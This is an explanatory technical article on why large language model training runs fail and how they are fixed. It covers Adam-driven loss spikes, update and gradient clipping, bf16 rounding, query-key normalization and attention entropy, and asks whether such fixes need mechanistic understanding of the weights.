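# Training stability fixes found by measuring activations and logits, and whether they count as understanding a model's weights

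## What can be measured inside a model while it trains

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and training one can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million in rental costs. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Runs on this scale sometimes fail. The model's prediction error rises sharply when it should gradually decrease, and in the worst cases it never comes back down.

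Engineers have rescued failing training runs, and prevented later failures, by plotting a few numbers from inside the network and changing the training procedure when a plot looked wrong. They mostly did this without knowing what the network had learned or where it was stored. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that people still understand very little about how these networks work. Engineers can fix training without that understanding partly because of which numbers they can measure.

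### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer has weights, which are the stored numbers that training adjusts, and activations, which are the numbers it computes from those weights as it processes an input. The activations change with each input, even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, each vector has 16,384 numbers and passes through 126 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which every component reads from and writes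 to. At the first layer the stream represents the current token, and near the last layer it usually represents the network's prediction of the next one.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. The feedforward part multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix. In most current models, a step called layer normalization comes before each part. It shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have mean zero and standard deviation one, then applies a learned gain and offset. This is meant to keep the numbers in a range that suits training.

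Attention runs in parallel units called heads, 128 per layer in Llama 3.1 405B. A head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$ and divides by the square root of their length $d_h$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

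This number is the attention logit. Nothing in the formula limits its size. If the queries and the keys both double, the logit quadruples.

The head then needs to turn its logits into shares that add up to one, and it does so with the softmax function. For a list of logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the shares, because only the differences matter. Multiplying them by ten gives logits of 20, 10 and 0, and the first token then gets more than 99.99 percent. A head whose logits keep growing in this way therefore ends up giving almost all of the share to a single token. The shares are confusingly called attention weights, although they are activations. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied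 by its share.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, called an output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

### How training changes the weights

During training the correct next token is known, so each prediction can be scored. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Engineers plot the average of this loss over a batch of text.

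The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, by an amount proportional to a setting called the learning rate. Too low a learning rate wastes computing time, and too high a rate can make training unstable.

Most transformers train with a more elaborate rule, Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, define both in terms of $g_t$, the gradient at step $t$. The first is an average of recent gradients:

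$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}$$

The second, the second-moment estimate, does the same for the squares of those gradients:

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

With the default settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average reaches back about ten steps and the second about a thousand. Both start at zero, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to correct for the low start, which the hats below indicate. The weight $\theta$ then moves by

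$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, by default $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes Adam adaptive. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 10. Plain gradient descent would move the second weight ten thousand times as far. Under Adam, $\sqrt{v_t}$ is about the size of each weight's gradient, so both weights move by about $\eta$ per step. But $v_t$ is a slow average, so when gradients change quickly, the step can be far too large or too small until $v_t$ catches up.

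### Number formats

Computers store all of these quantities as binary numbers of limited length, and that limit causes some training failures. The traditional format uses 32 bits. Much of the computation in large models uses bf16, a 16-bit format that takes half the memory and runs faster. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes it as the default precision for large-model training.

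A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction (Qiu and Yao, 2025, *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*). The exponent gives the two powers of two that the number lies between, and the fraction gives its position in that interval. The 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits, so bf16 covers the same wide range. Bf16 is shorter because its fraction has seven bits instead of 23.

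Seven bits give bf16 $2^7 = 128$ evenly spaced values from each power of two to the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Between 1 and 2 the gap is 1/128. Between 128 and 256 it is 1, so bf16 can represent 200 and 201 but not 200.4. Around 10,000 it is 64. In an example from Qiu and Yao, a sum that should be about −4.704 is rounded to −4.71875, the nearest available value, because the gap there is 1/32.

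The gaps between representable numbers are 65,536 times smaller in the 32-bit format than in bf16. *ST-MoE* (2022) gives the same factor for how much worse rounding errors can be in bf16. The paper is about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks.

This matters in practice because softmax depends on the differences between logits. Logits of 200 and 200.4, for example, should give shares of about 0.40 and 0.60, but bf16 stores both as 200, so the shares become equal. An upward drift shared by all the logits would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) describes how the representable values spread apart as the logits grow, so rounding can erase small differences before the softmax is computed.

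Rounding can also erase small weight updates. Adding 0.001 to a bf16 weight just above 1 leaves it unchanged, because the result rounds back to the original value. The usual fix, also used in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and convert to bf16 only for the computation.

### Three depths of inspection

An engineer with a failing training run can watch only the loss, collect statistics from inside the network, or try to trace the mechanism behind the failure. These options differ greatly in how much work they take and in what they reveal.

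Engineers can track the loss without looking inside the model. Bai and colleagues recount that when the loss suddenly rose during the training of PaLM, a large Google language model, the team restarted from an earlier saved copy and skipped the batch of data on which the rise had occurred. But the loss reacts late. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights and deliberately degraded the arithmetic that computes its attention gradients. In one run, a measure of the weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. During those steps, the loss and the overall size of the gradient were both still falling, so an engineer watching only those two curves would have thought the run was healthy.

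Statistical inspection means measuring summary statistics inside the network, such as norms (the overall size of a vector or matrix), maxima and entropies, without trying to determine what the weights compute. Teams now do this routinely. The developers of the language model *K2-V2* (2025) tracked gradient and parameter norms alongside loss spikes. The developers of the video model *Summer-22B* (2026) recorded the size of the gradients, weights and weight updates in every layer, and treated values outside the range predicted by theory as an early warning.

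In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) predicted a training failure from the largest attention logit, without needing to know what any head was attending to or why. This maximum is one value among many; Llama 3.1 405B, for example, computes roughly 540 billion attention logits on a text of 8,192 tokens. They trained models of several sizes at several learning rates and recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the way the maximum grew with model size, and the curve predicted that it would exceed 10,000 in a model of 4.8 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

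Some of these statistics are awkward to collect. Most current models compute attention with flash attention, which saves memory by never writing out the full table of logits, so recording the maximum requires altering a low-level program or repeating part of the computation. Other statistics can mislead, because a number computed from the weights may be a poor guide to what the weights do. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores the sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Some teams monitor how similar the router's weight vectors are to one another, on the theory that high similarity means redundancy. Huang and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to all of them raises the similarity without changing any routing decision. In the released models they compared, the similarity was about zero in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, though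 the two routers were almost equally even in how they spread their probabilities over the experts.

Mechanistic analysis traces how particular weights or operations produce a behaviour. Gao and colleagues did this for a small skill, closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To make the analysis feasible, they trained transformers in which most weights are zero (about 999 in every thousand in the sparsest). In the model they studied, one neuron in the first layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to where the string has to close. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

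Two results support this explanation. When the researchers froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, the model still did the tasks, and when they removed only the circuits, it did badly. They also predicted mistakes nobody had seen by studying another circuit, which computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a longer text would dilute the average, and the model did go wrong on long lists. Ordinary, non-sparse models of similar ability also went wrong on them.

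The method is labor-intensive. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, on models far less capable than commercial ones, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep their models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since analyzed the same string-closing circuit at the level of single weights. An earlier success was on a similar scale. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fully worked out how small transformers do modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock, and found that the networks convert it into rotation about a circle.

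Mechanistic analysis can also study the arithmetic of training. Qiu and Yao traced one kind of training failure, operation by operation, to biased rounding, and Huang and colleagues designed their update monitor around that explanation. Mechanistic analysis is therefore not sharply separate from statistical inspection, since a summary number can rest on a detailed theory of what goes wrong. But a theory of how rounding errors build up doesn't explain what the weights encode.

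The distinction matters because some people argue that an AI's efforts to improve itself would stall unless it understood its own weights. Human engineers already build networks whose weights they largely do not understand, so their fixes test the claim. If they found the fixes that kept large models trainable by using loss curves and statistics, then at least this part of making better models does not require mechanistic understanding, and an AI could presumably do it the same way. If the fixes worked only after someone had traced the cause, the claim looks stronger. The order of measurement, fix and explanation in each case is therefore important.

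## Loss spikes and the optimizer's outdated averages

A loss spike is a sudden, sharp rise in the training loss. Many spikes pass within a few steps, but sometimes the loss stays high, and a run that never recovers has diverged. Engineers had a working remedy for spikes before anyone could explain them. Most later explanations point to Adam's second-moment estimate, its running average of squared gradients.

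### Going back and skipping data

The loss spiked roughly 20 times when Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, in 2022, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's remedy. The team restarted training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike, and skipped the 200 to 500 batches of text that the model had seen just before and during the spike, which then did not come back.

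When the team later fed the skipped batches to the model, the loss didn't spike, so bad text alone couldn't have caused the earlier spikes. The batches could only have caused them in combination with the run's weights and Adam's averages at the time.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the LLM360 project, describes a similar case in more detail. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked almost at once. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past the same point without a spike. Four later restarts from step 199,500 also got past it. If the replay used the same batches, only its slightly different weights and averages can explain the difference. Another spike near step 200,520 led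 to more than forty restarts from a single checkpoint before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint got the run past it.

Skipping data may therefore only put the problem off. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested this on a model with 162 million weights, which they trained at a deliberately high learning rate to provoke spikes. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average, and also restored an earlier state of the optimizer. More spikes followed anyway. (Most of their paper is about a slower kind of divergence, which comes from drifting output logits.)

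The researchers also looked at the worst prediction during one spike. The model had to complete the word "Commandery", and its loss on that token was 610, while the average loss late in training is typically around 2 or 3. When the researchers replaced the token "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. There is nothing wrong with such text, so it's hard to see how anyone could filter it out in advance.

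### The first diagnoses

Molybog and colleagues at Meta tried to reproduce PaLM's loss spikes with different hardware, code and data. They trained models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights. The two smallest had no explosive spikes, and the 65-billion-weight model had moderate ones. The largest had many, but it recovered from most of them on its own within about a dozen steps.

They then measured the size of the gradient in each layer. Around two spikes in the largest model, gradients in the early layers were orders of magnitude smaller than in the later ones, and in four layers they had been well below $10^{-8}$, the value of $\varepsilon$. This constant in Adam's denominator is normally too small to matter. But if a weight has a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$, then $\sqrt{v_t}$ is also $10^{-10}$, and Adam divides $10^{-10}$ by roughly $10^{-8}$. The weight moves at about 1 percent of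 its usual speed, so a layer of such weights is nearly frozen.

According to their theory, the spike starts when this layer starts updating again. The rest of the model keeps changing, and eventually some batch requires different features from the early layers and produces a large gradient there. If the gradient in the example jumps to $10^{-6}$, the next update is about 43 percent of the learning rate (with their settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$). The whole layer changes at once, which damages features that the later layers depend on. That makes the next gradient even larger, and the damage grows until the gradients start to vary from step to step again and the updates return to normal.

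The theory also requires that the layer's gradients have been nearly the same for many steps, which is likely when the weights barely move and large batches average out the noise. Researchers can recognize such a layer from the ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ across its weights. The ratios form a bell curve around zero in healthy layers, but they formed two humps in the suspect layers. Where the gradients were most alike, the humps were near +0.92 and −0.92, so nearly every weight was about to move a full step in one direction or the other. Molybog and colleagues found no two-humped layers in the two models that never spiked.

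This would explain why PaLM's skipped batches were harmless later. A batch with an unusually large gradient sets off a spike only if it arrives while some layer is in this state. The theory matches the snapshots well, but that isn't a controlled test. The authors blame Adam partly because every large training run until then had used some version of it, and they say checking this would take a similar run with another optimizer. They also can't explain why the loss recovers from some spikes but not others.

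In the same year, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, found a simpler warning sign. They were training CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, with up to about a billion weights. For each weight matrix they compared the current squared gradients with Adam's average of them:

$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\left(g_t^2 / v_t\right)}$$

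This number is about 1 if the second-moment estimate is up to date. A high value means Adam is dividing by too small a number and taking too large a step. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and suddenly becomes 10. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ only rises from 1 to 1.099, so the formula gives 9.5 for that weight. With $\beta_2 = 0.9$, $v_t$ rises to 10.9 and the formula gives 3.0.

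Of the 30 loss spikes the researchers detected, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in this number. They estimated a 1 percent probability that a loss spike would follow such a jump by chance. The jumps predicted spikes only in the patch embedding, the first layer of the image network, which turns small squares of the image into vectors. An average over the whole network could easily have hidden the signal.

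In both diagnoses, the gradients at the start of the network stay small for a long time and then suddenly grow, so Adam takes steps that are too large. The CLIP version requires only an average that lags behind, not $\varepsilon$ or a frozen layer.

In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2025) assumed that spikes come from sudden growth in the gradient norm and looked for conditions that would keep it small. Each attention or feedforward part adds its output to the residual stream, so when the gradient passes backwards through the layers, each part can multiply it by at most $1 + s$, where $s$ measures how strongly the part's output reacts to its input. Over 100 parts, the gradient can grow by a factor of up to 2.7 if $s = 0.01$, and nearly 14,000 if $s = 0.1$.

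Takase and colleagues derived two conditions for stable training, "small sub-layers" and a "large shortcut". The sub-layers are the attention and feedforward parts, and the shortcut is the residual stream that runs past them. A large stream helps because layer normalization divides by its size, so a given change in the stream affects each sub-layer less. Meeting both conditions involves scaling up the token vectors that enter the network and starting the weights at small values. In their experiments, models that met both conditions trained without spikes. This explains more about what makes a network prone to spikes than about why a spike starts at a particular step.

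### A spike with a single weight

Bai and colleagues give the clearest account of the timing. They reduced the problem to a single weight $\theta$ with the loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$ and has gradient $\theta$. Plain gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta$ at each step, so it converges for any learning rate $\eta$ below 2. Adam, with a learning rate far below 2, lowers the loss smoothly for hundreds of steps, and then the loss shoots up.

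Adam's effective step size is $a = \eta/\sqrt{v_t}$. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the gradients shrink, so $v_t$ shrinks and $a$ grows. Eventually $a$ becomes so large that the weight overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Without momentum ($\beta_1 = 0$), this happens when $a$ passes 2.

Momentum raises the limit. If $a$ stays roughly constant over a few steps, the weight follows the rule

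$$\theta_{t+1} = \left[1 + \beta_1 - (1-\beta_1)\,a\right]\theta_t - \beta_1\,\theta_{t-1}$$

Exactly at the limit, the weight jumps back and forth between two points at equal distances from the minimum, for example −1, 1, −1. Putting these values into the rule gives

$$-1 = 1 + \beta_1 - (1-\beta_1)\,a + \beta_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = 2\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the limit is $2 \times 1.9/0.1 = 38$. This is much higher than 2 because momentum averages gradients of alternating sign, which mostly cancel. Bai and colleagues ran the experiment with many learning rates, and each time the loss began to spike when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reached about 38.

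Passing the limit would do little harm if $v_t$ rose as soon as the gradients did, since the steps would then shrink again. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the gradients started to grow when the run became unstable at step 782, but $\sqrt{v_t}$ kept falling by about half a percent per step until step 845. Each new squared gradient counts for only 1 percent of the average, and at first the new values were too small to raise it. A fall at that rate over 63 steps makes the effective step about 37 percent larger, when it is already too large. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$ instead, $v_t$ kept up with the gradients and the loss only oscillated a little.

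Adam spikes even on the curve $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which has the same curvature everywhere, so changing curvature isn't necessary for a spike. This counts against the rival explanation that the loss surface curves more sharply as the loss falls, until the usual step is too large. The example doesn't rule out a role for curvature in real networks, where Bai and colleagues think rising curvature and outdated averages probably both contribute.

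### Predicting spikes in real networks

A network has a different curvature in every direction, so the researchers needed to know which direction matters. Their answer was the direction of the gradient. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, one step of plain gradient descent changes the loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

The loss rises when this is positive, meaning that the curvature along the gradient, $g^\top H g/\lVert g\rVert^2$, is greater than $2/\eta$. Bai and colleagues applied the same test to Adam after rescaling $H$ to account for momentum and the division by $\sqrt{v_t}$.

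In a small network trained to fit a curve, the loss spiked seven times. The largest curvature in any direction passed the limit ten times, so on its own it would have given false alarms. The loss spiked only when the curvature along the gradient also passed the limit.

They then trained a transformer with about 10 million weights, whose loss also spiked seven times. Here the random choice of batches made the measurement noisy, so they took the lowest value over three consecutive steps. This version of the predictor matched all seven spikes. The result is impressive, but it covers only seven spikes in one small model. The three steps also include the one after the step being measured, so the smoothed value is better at confirming that a run has become unstable than at warning of it beforehand.

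The largest model they tested had 187 million weights. They examined one spike in it closely and found the expected pattern. They say that measuring the curvature would take a lot of computation for models with many more than 200 million weights, and PaLM had 2,700 times that many. Their proofs cover only the case of a single weight.

Others have started to build on this work. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) studies how spikes depend on the mismatch in how far back Adam's two averages reach, and extends the analysis to loss curves that are steeper than a parabola. *COPUS* uses the mechanism to explain spikes that appeared when its developers increased the batch size and learning rate together partway through training. Because $v_t$ still reflected the old gradients, the updates were too large for a few steps.

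### What the fixes require

The simplest fix is to lower $\beta_2$, which gives the second-moment estimate a shorter memory. An engineer can try this while measuring only the loss. Lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the number of spikes in the 10-million-weight and 187-million-weight transformers, and could remove them entirely in the CLIP models, but setting it too low slowed learning. Many developers of large models already used 0.95 or less when Bai and colleagues explained why it helps. Molybog and colleagues saw all those spikes in a model trained with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so lowering it isn't a complete cure.

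Update clipping uses one extra measurement, $\mathrm{RMS}_t$ from the CLIP study. Whenever it rises above 1 for a weight matrix, the optimizer divides that matrix's learning rate by it. This adds little computation, because Adam already stores both the gradients and their running average. In the largest CLIP model, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues got better accuracy with update clipping than with a lower $\beta_2$ or with ordinary gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed threshold. The method comes from AdaFactor, a 2018 optimizer. Its inventors had already noticed that the second-moment estimate could be out of date, but this caused them trouble only when they didn't raise the learning rate gradually at the start.

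Ordinary gradient clipping requires measuring only the gradient norm, but a threshold that works well early in training can work badly later. *ZCLIP* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a threshold of 1. Early on, when the norm averages 0.8, a norm of 1.2 gets clipped. Later, the average may be 0.2, and a norm of 0.9 isn't clipped even though it is more than four times the average.

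Their method, ZClip, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gradient norm and computes how unusual the current norm is:

$$z = \frac{\lVert g\rVert - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If $z$ is above 2.5, ZClip shrinks the gradient until its norm is $\mu + (2.5^2/z)\,\sigma$, so the most extreme gradients end up with norms closest to the average. In the example, if $\sigma$ is 0.05, a norm of 0.9 has a $z$ of 14 and shrinks to about 0.22. ZClip then uses the reduced norm to update its averages, so that one spike doesn't raise the clipping threshold enough to let the next one through.

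The researchers tested ZClip on a model with a billion weights and a learning rate of 0.003. The run diverged early both without clipping and with a fixed clipping threshold of 1, but it remained stable with ZClip. They used $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the setting that the other studies found most prone to spikes, so it's unclear how much ZClip would help at a lower value.

Takase and colleagues make all of their changes before the first training step, so their approach requires an analysis of the architecture but no measurements during training. Kumar and colleagues point out that it offers no way to respond once training has begun. Developers also choose before training whether to include a learned gain in the normalization layers, and some leave it out. Chen and colleagues compared five pairs of runs that differed only in whether they had this gain, and found fast spikes in every run without it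 and in none of the runs with it.

The diagnoses sometimes lead to different fixes. Molybog and colleagues suggest making $\varepsilon$ smaller, or even zero, so that layers with tiny gradients don't freeze. Bai and colleagues raised it to 0.1 at the start of a spike in a small network, and the spike disappeared. Both could be right, because a large $\varepsilon$ limits the step size however small $v_t$ becomes, and a very small one prevents the freeze that Molybog and colleagues think comes before a spike. But an engineer who knew only that Adam's denominator was the problem wouldn't know whether to raise or lower $\varepsilon$.

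None of these fixes depends on knowing what the model's weights represent. The theories behind them describe the optimizer and how gradients pass through layers, and would apply much the same whether the model was learning English, chess or nothing useful. These theories are still real explanations, and Bai and colleagues' goes well beyond plotting a measurement. However, it came after the main fixes and largely explained why they worked.

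### How often large models spike now

Public training logs show that spikes are still common. The LLM360 project's *K2-V2*, a model with 70 billion weights, trained for 1.25 million steps. Its developers counted a step as a spike if its loss was more than five typical deviations above the median over the preceding 1 percent of training. The vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40 percent of the run.

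Most of these spikes didn't need a response. The developers distinguished narrow spikes, which usually corrected themselves, from wide ones, which sometimes left the model worse at other tasks. To avoid needless restarts, their monitoring program went back to a checkpoint only if the loss stayed above one threshold for a whole window of steps and passed a second, higher threshold.

The same project's *K2-Horizon* applies the same definition of a spike to a family of models. The figures below separate spikes on the path to the finished model from those on branches that the engineers abandoned when they went back to a checkpoint. A rollback here means returning to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

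| Model (weights) | Steps | Spikes on final path | Spikes on abandoned branches | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
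| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The largest model had 154 spikes on its final path, or about one every 2,900 steps. Most were brief, and half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. The model with 7 billion weights spiked far more often than the ones with 32 and 36 billion, so size alone doesn't explain how often a model spikes. All the models used $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and gradient clipping with a threshold of 1, so these two precautions together don't eliminate spikes.

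The developers suspect that the learning rate explains why spikes came at different times in different models. In K2-V2 and the smallest K2-Horizon model, it fell gradually over the run, and most spikes came early. In the other K2-Horizon models, it stayed at its peak, and spikes continued throughout. This explanation seems plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with both learning rate schedules. Molybog and colleagues instead saw spikes become more frequent late in training, as the gradients in more and more layers fell below $\varepsilon$.

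*K2-Horizon* also tested whether the gradient norm gives any warning of a spike. It helped predict one only in the last ten steps before it, when an increase of one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) nearly doubled the odds. Between 11 and 100 steps before, it had no measurable predictive value. The developers don't treat even the late rise as a true warning, because it may already be part of the spike. The ten-step window is about as short as the one to eight steps that the CLIP study found, which is enough time for a program that adjusts every update to act but too little for an engineer watching a plot.

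Some runs are much more stable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-weight model for 80,957 steps, again with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Their program skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm went above 5. Only two batches triggered this, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so the run skipped ten updates. After the early steps, ordinary clipping affected only 0.16 percent of updates. These figures count large gradients, not jumps in the loss, so they aren't directly comparable with the K2 numbers. The model was also far smaller than most of the K2 models and trained for fewer steps.

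The stable run followed some failed ones. In one earlier attempt, the gradient norm in the first block of the network grew past 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. The team changed the attention code, the order of the data and the learning rate, among other things, but nothing helped until they replaced the layers that computed in 8-bit integers with bf16 ones. The 8-bit layers rounded each weight to a grid, and Adam was training the grid's spacing along with the other parameters. Adam takes steps of about the same size however small the gradient is, so a weak but steady gradient had kept widening the spacing until the rounding swamped the weights. The team stopped training the spacing and instead recalculated it from the weights at every step.

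## Growing attention logits and query-key normalization

Attention logits have no fixed upper limit, and in some large models they grow during training until many heads attend to only one token at a time and the loss diverges. The usual remedy is query-key normalization, or QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before the head takes their dot product. Google researchers adopted it after looking at the logits in failing runs.

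### The failure at 8 billion weights

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small squares and processes them as tokens. The largest standard ViT had about 4 billion weights when a Google team set out to train one with 22 billion. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) reports that once the team's models reached about 8 billion weights, the loss began to diverge after a few thousand training steps.

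The team found extremely large attention logits in these runs. The attention weights had become almost one-hot, which means that each token gave nearly all of its attention to a single token. The researchers responded by applying layer normalization (LN) to the queries and keys:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{LN}(q_i)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Query-key normalization stopped the divergence in a model with 8 billion weights, and the full ViT-22B then trained for 177,000 steps. Dehghani and colleagues credit the method to then-unpublished work by Justin Gilmer and others.

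Language models mostly use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean:

$$\hat q = g \odot \frac{q}{\sqrt{\lVert q\rVert^2/d_h + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $g$ is a learned gain with one number per dimension, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is again a tiny constant. Keys are normalized the same way, with their own gain. If every entry of both gains is 1, the normalized vectors have length $\sqrt{d_h}$, so their dot product can't exceed $d_h$ and the logit can't exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$. In a head with 128 dimensions, every logit then lies between about −11.3 and 11.3. The diverging runs that Wortsman and colleagues used for their forecast had logits above 10,000.

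Training can still raise the limit that QK-norm places on attention logits by increasing the learned gains. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting information in a text, notes that ordinary logits also have a limit, since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. But that limit changes with the input, while the limit under QK-norm depends only on the gains.

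### What large logits do to a head

Suppose an attention head compares a query with only two keys, and the first key's logit is higher by 2. The first key's share of the attention is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Now suppose training doubles the lengths of the query and both keys without changing their directions. Every logit quadruples, so the gap becomes 8 and the first key's share becomes $1/(1+e^{-8})$, or 0.9997.

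The head has also become harder to correct. If $p$ is the first key's share, its derivative with respect to the gap is $p(1-p)$, which was 0.105 before the doubling and is 0.0003 after it, about 300 times smaller. If most of the attention is on the wrong key, the gradient through the softmax now does very little to move it.

Under QK-norm the doubling has no effect, because the normalization divides out the length. The head's attention can still become more concentrated, but only if the query and key directions align more closely or the gains grow.

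Henry, Dachapally and colleagues had proposed nearly the same change earlier, in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), but for a different purpose. They wanted to improve translation between languages with little training data, and their largest model had only 48 million weights. They worried that the softmax was suppressing useful signals. Logits of 760, 752 and 750 look similar, but the softmax gives the first token 99.96 percent of the attention, exactly as it would with logits of 12, 4 and 2.

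In QK-norm, Henry and colleagues scaled each query and key to length 1, so that their dot product became a cosine between −1 and 1. That range is too narrow on its own, because the scores of two keys could differ by at most 2, and even with only two keys, neither could receive more than 0.88 of the attention. So they multiplied the cosines by a learned number, which started at about 12 for the sentence lengths in their data. Across five language pairs, translations improved by an average of 0.93 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Part of the gain may have come from a different normalization that the new models also used elsewhere in the network. The researchers suspected that QK-norm let heads spread their attention more widely, but they wrote that finding out why it helps would take more research.

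### Attention entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If $A_{ij}$ is the share that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the entropy for token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

In the two-key example, an even split has an entropy of 0.69. The 0.88 share gives 0.37, and the 0.9997 share gives 0.003.

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple (2023) plotted attention entropy during training in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. In models for images, speech and translation, the loss became unstable at the same time as the entropy dropped sharply. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, the entropy fell to nearly zero in every attention layer and the run diverged.

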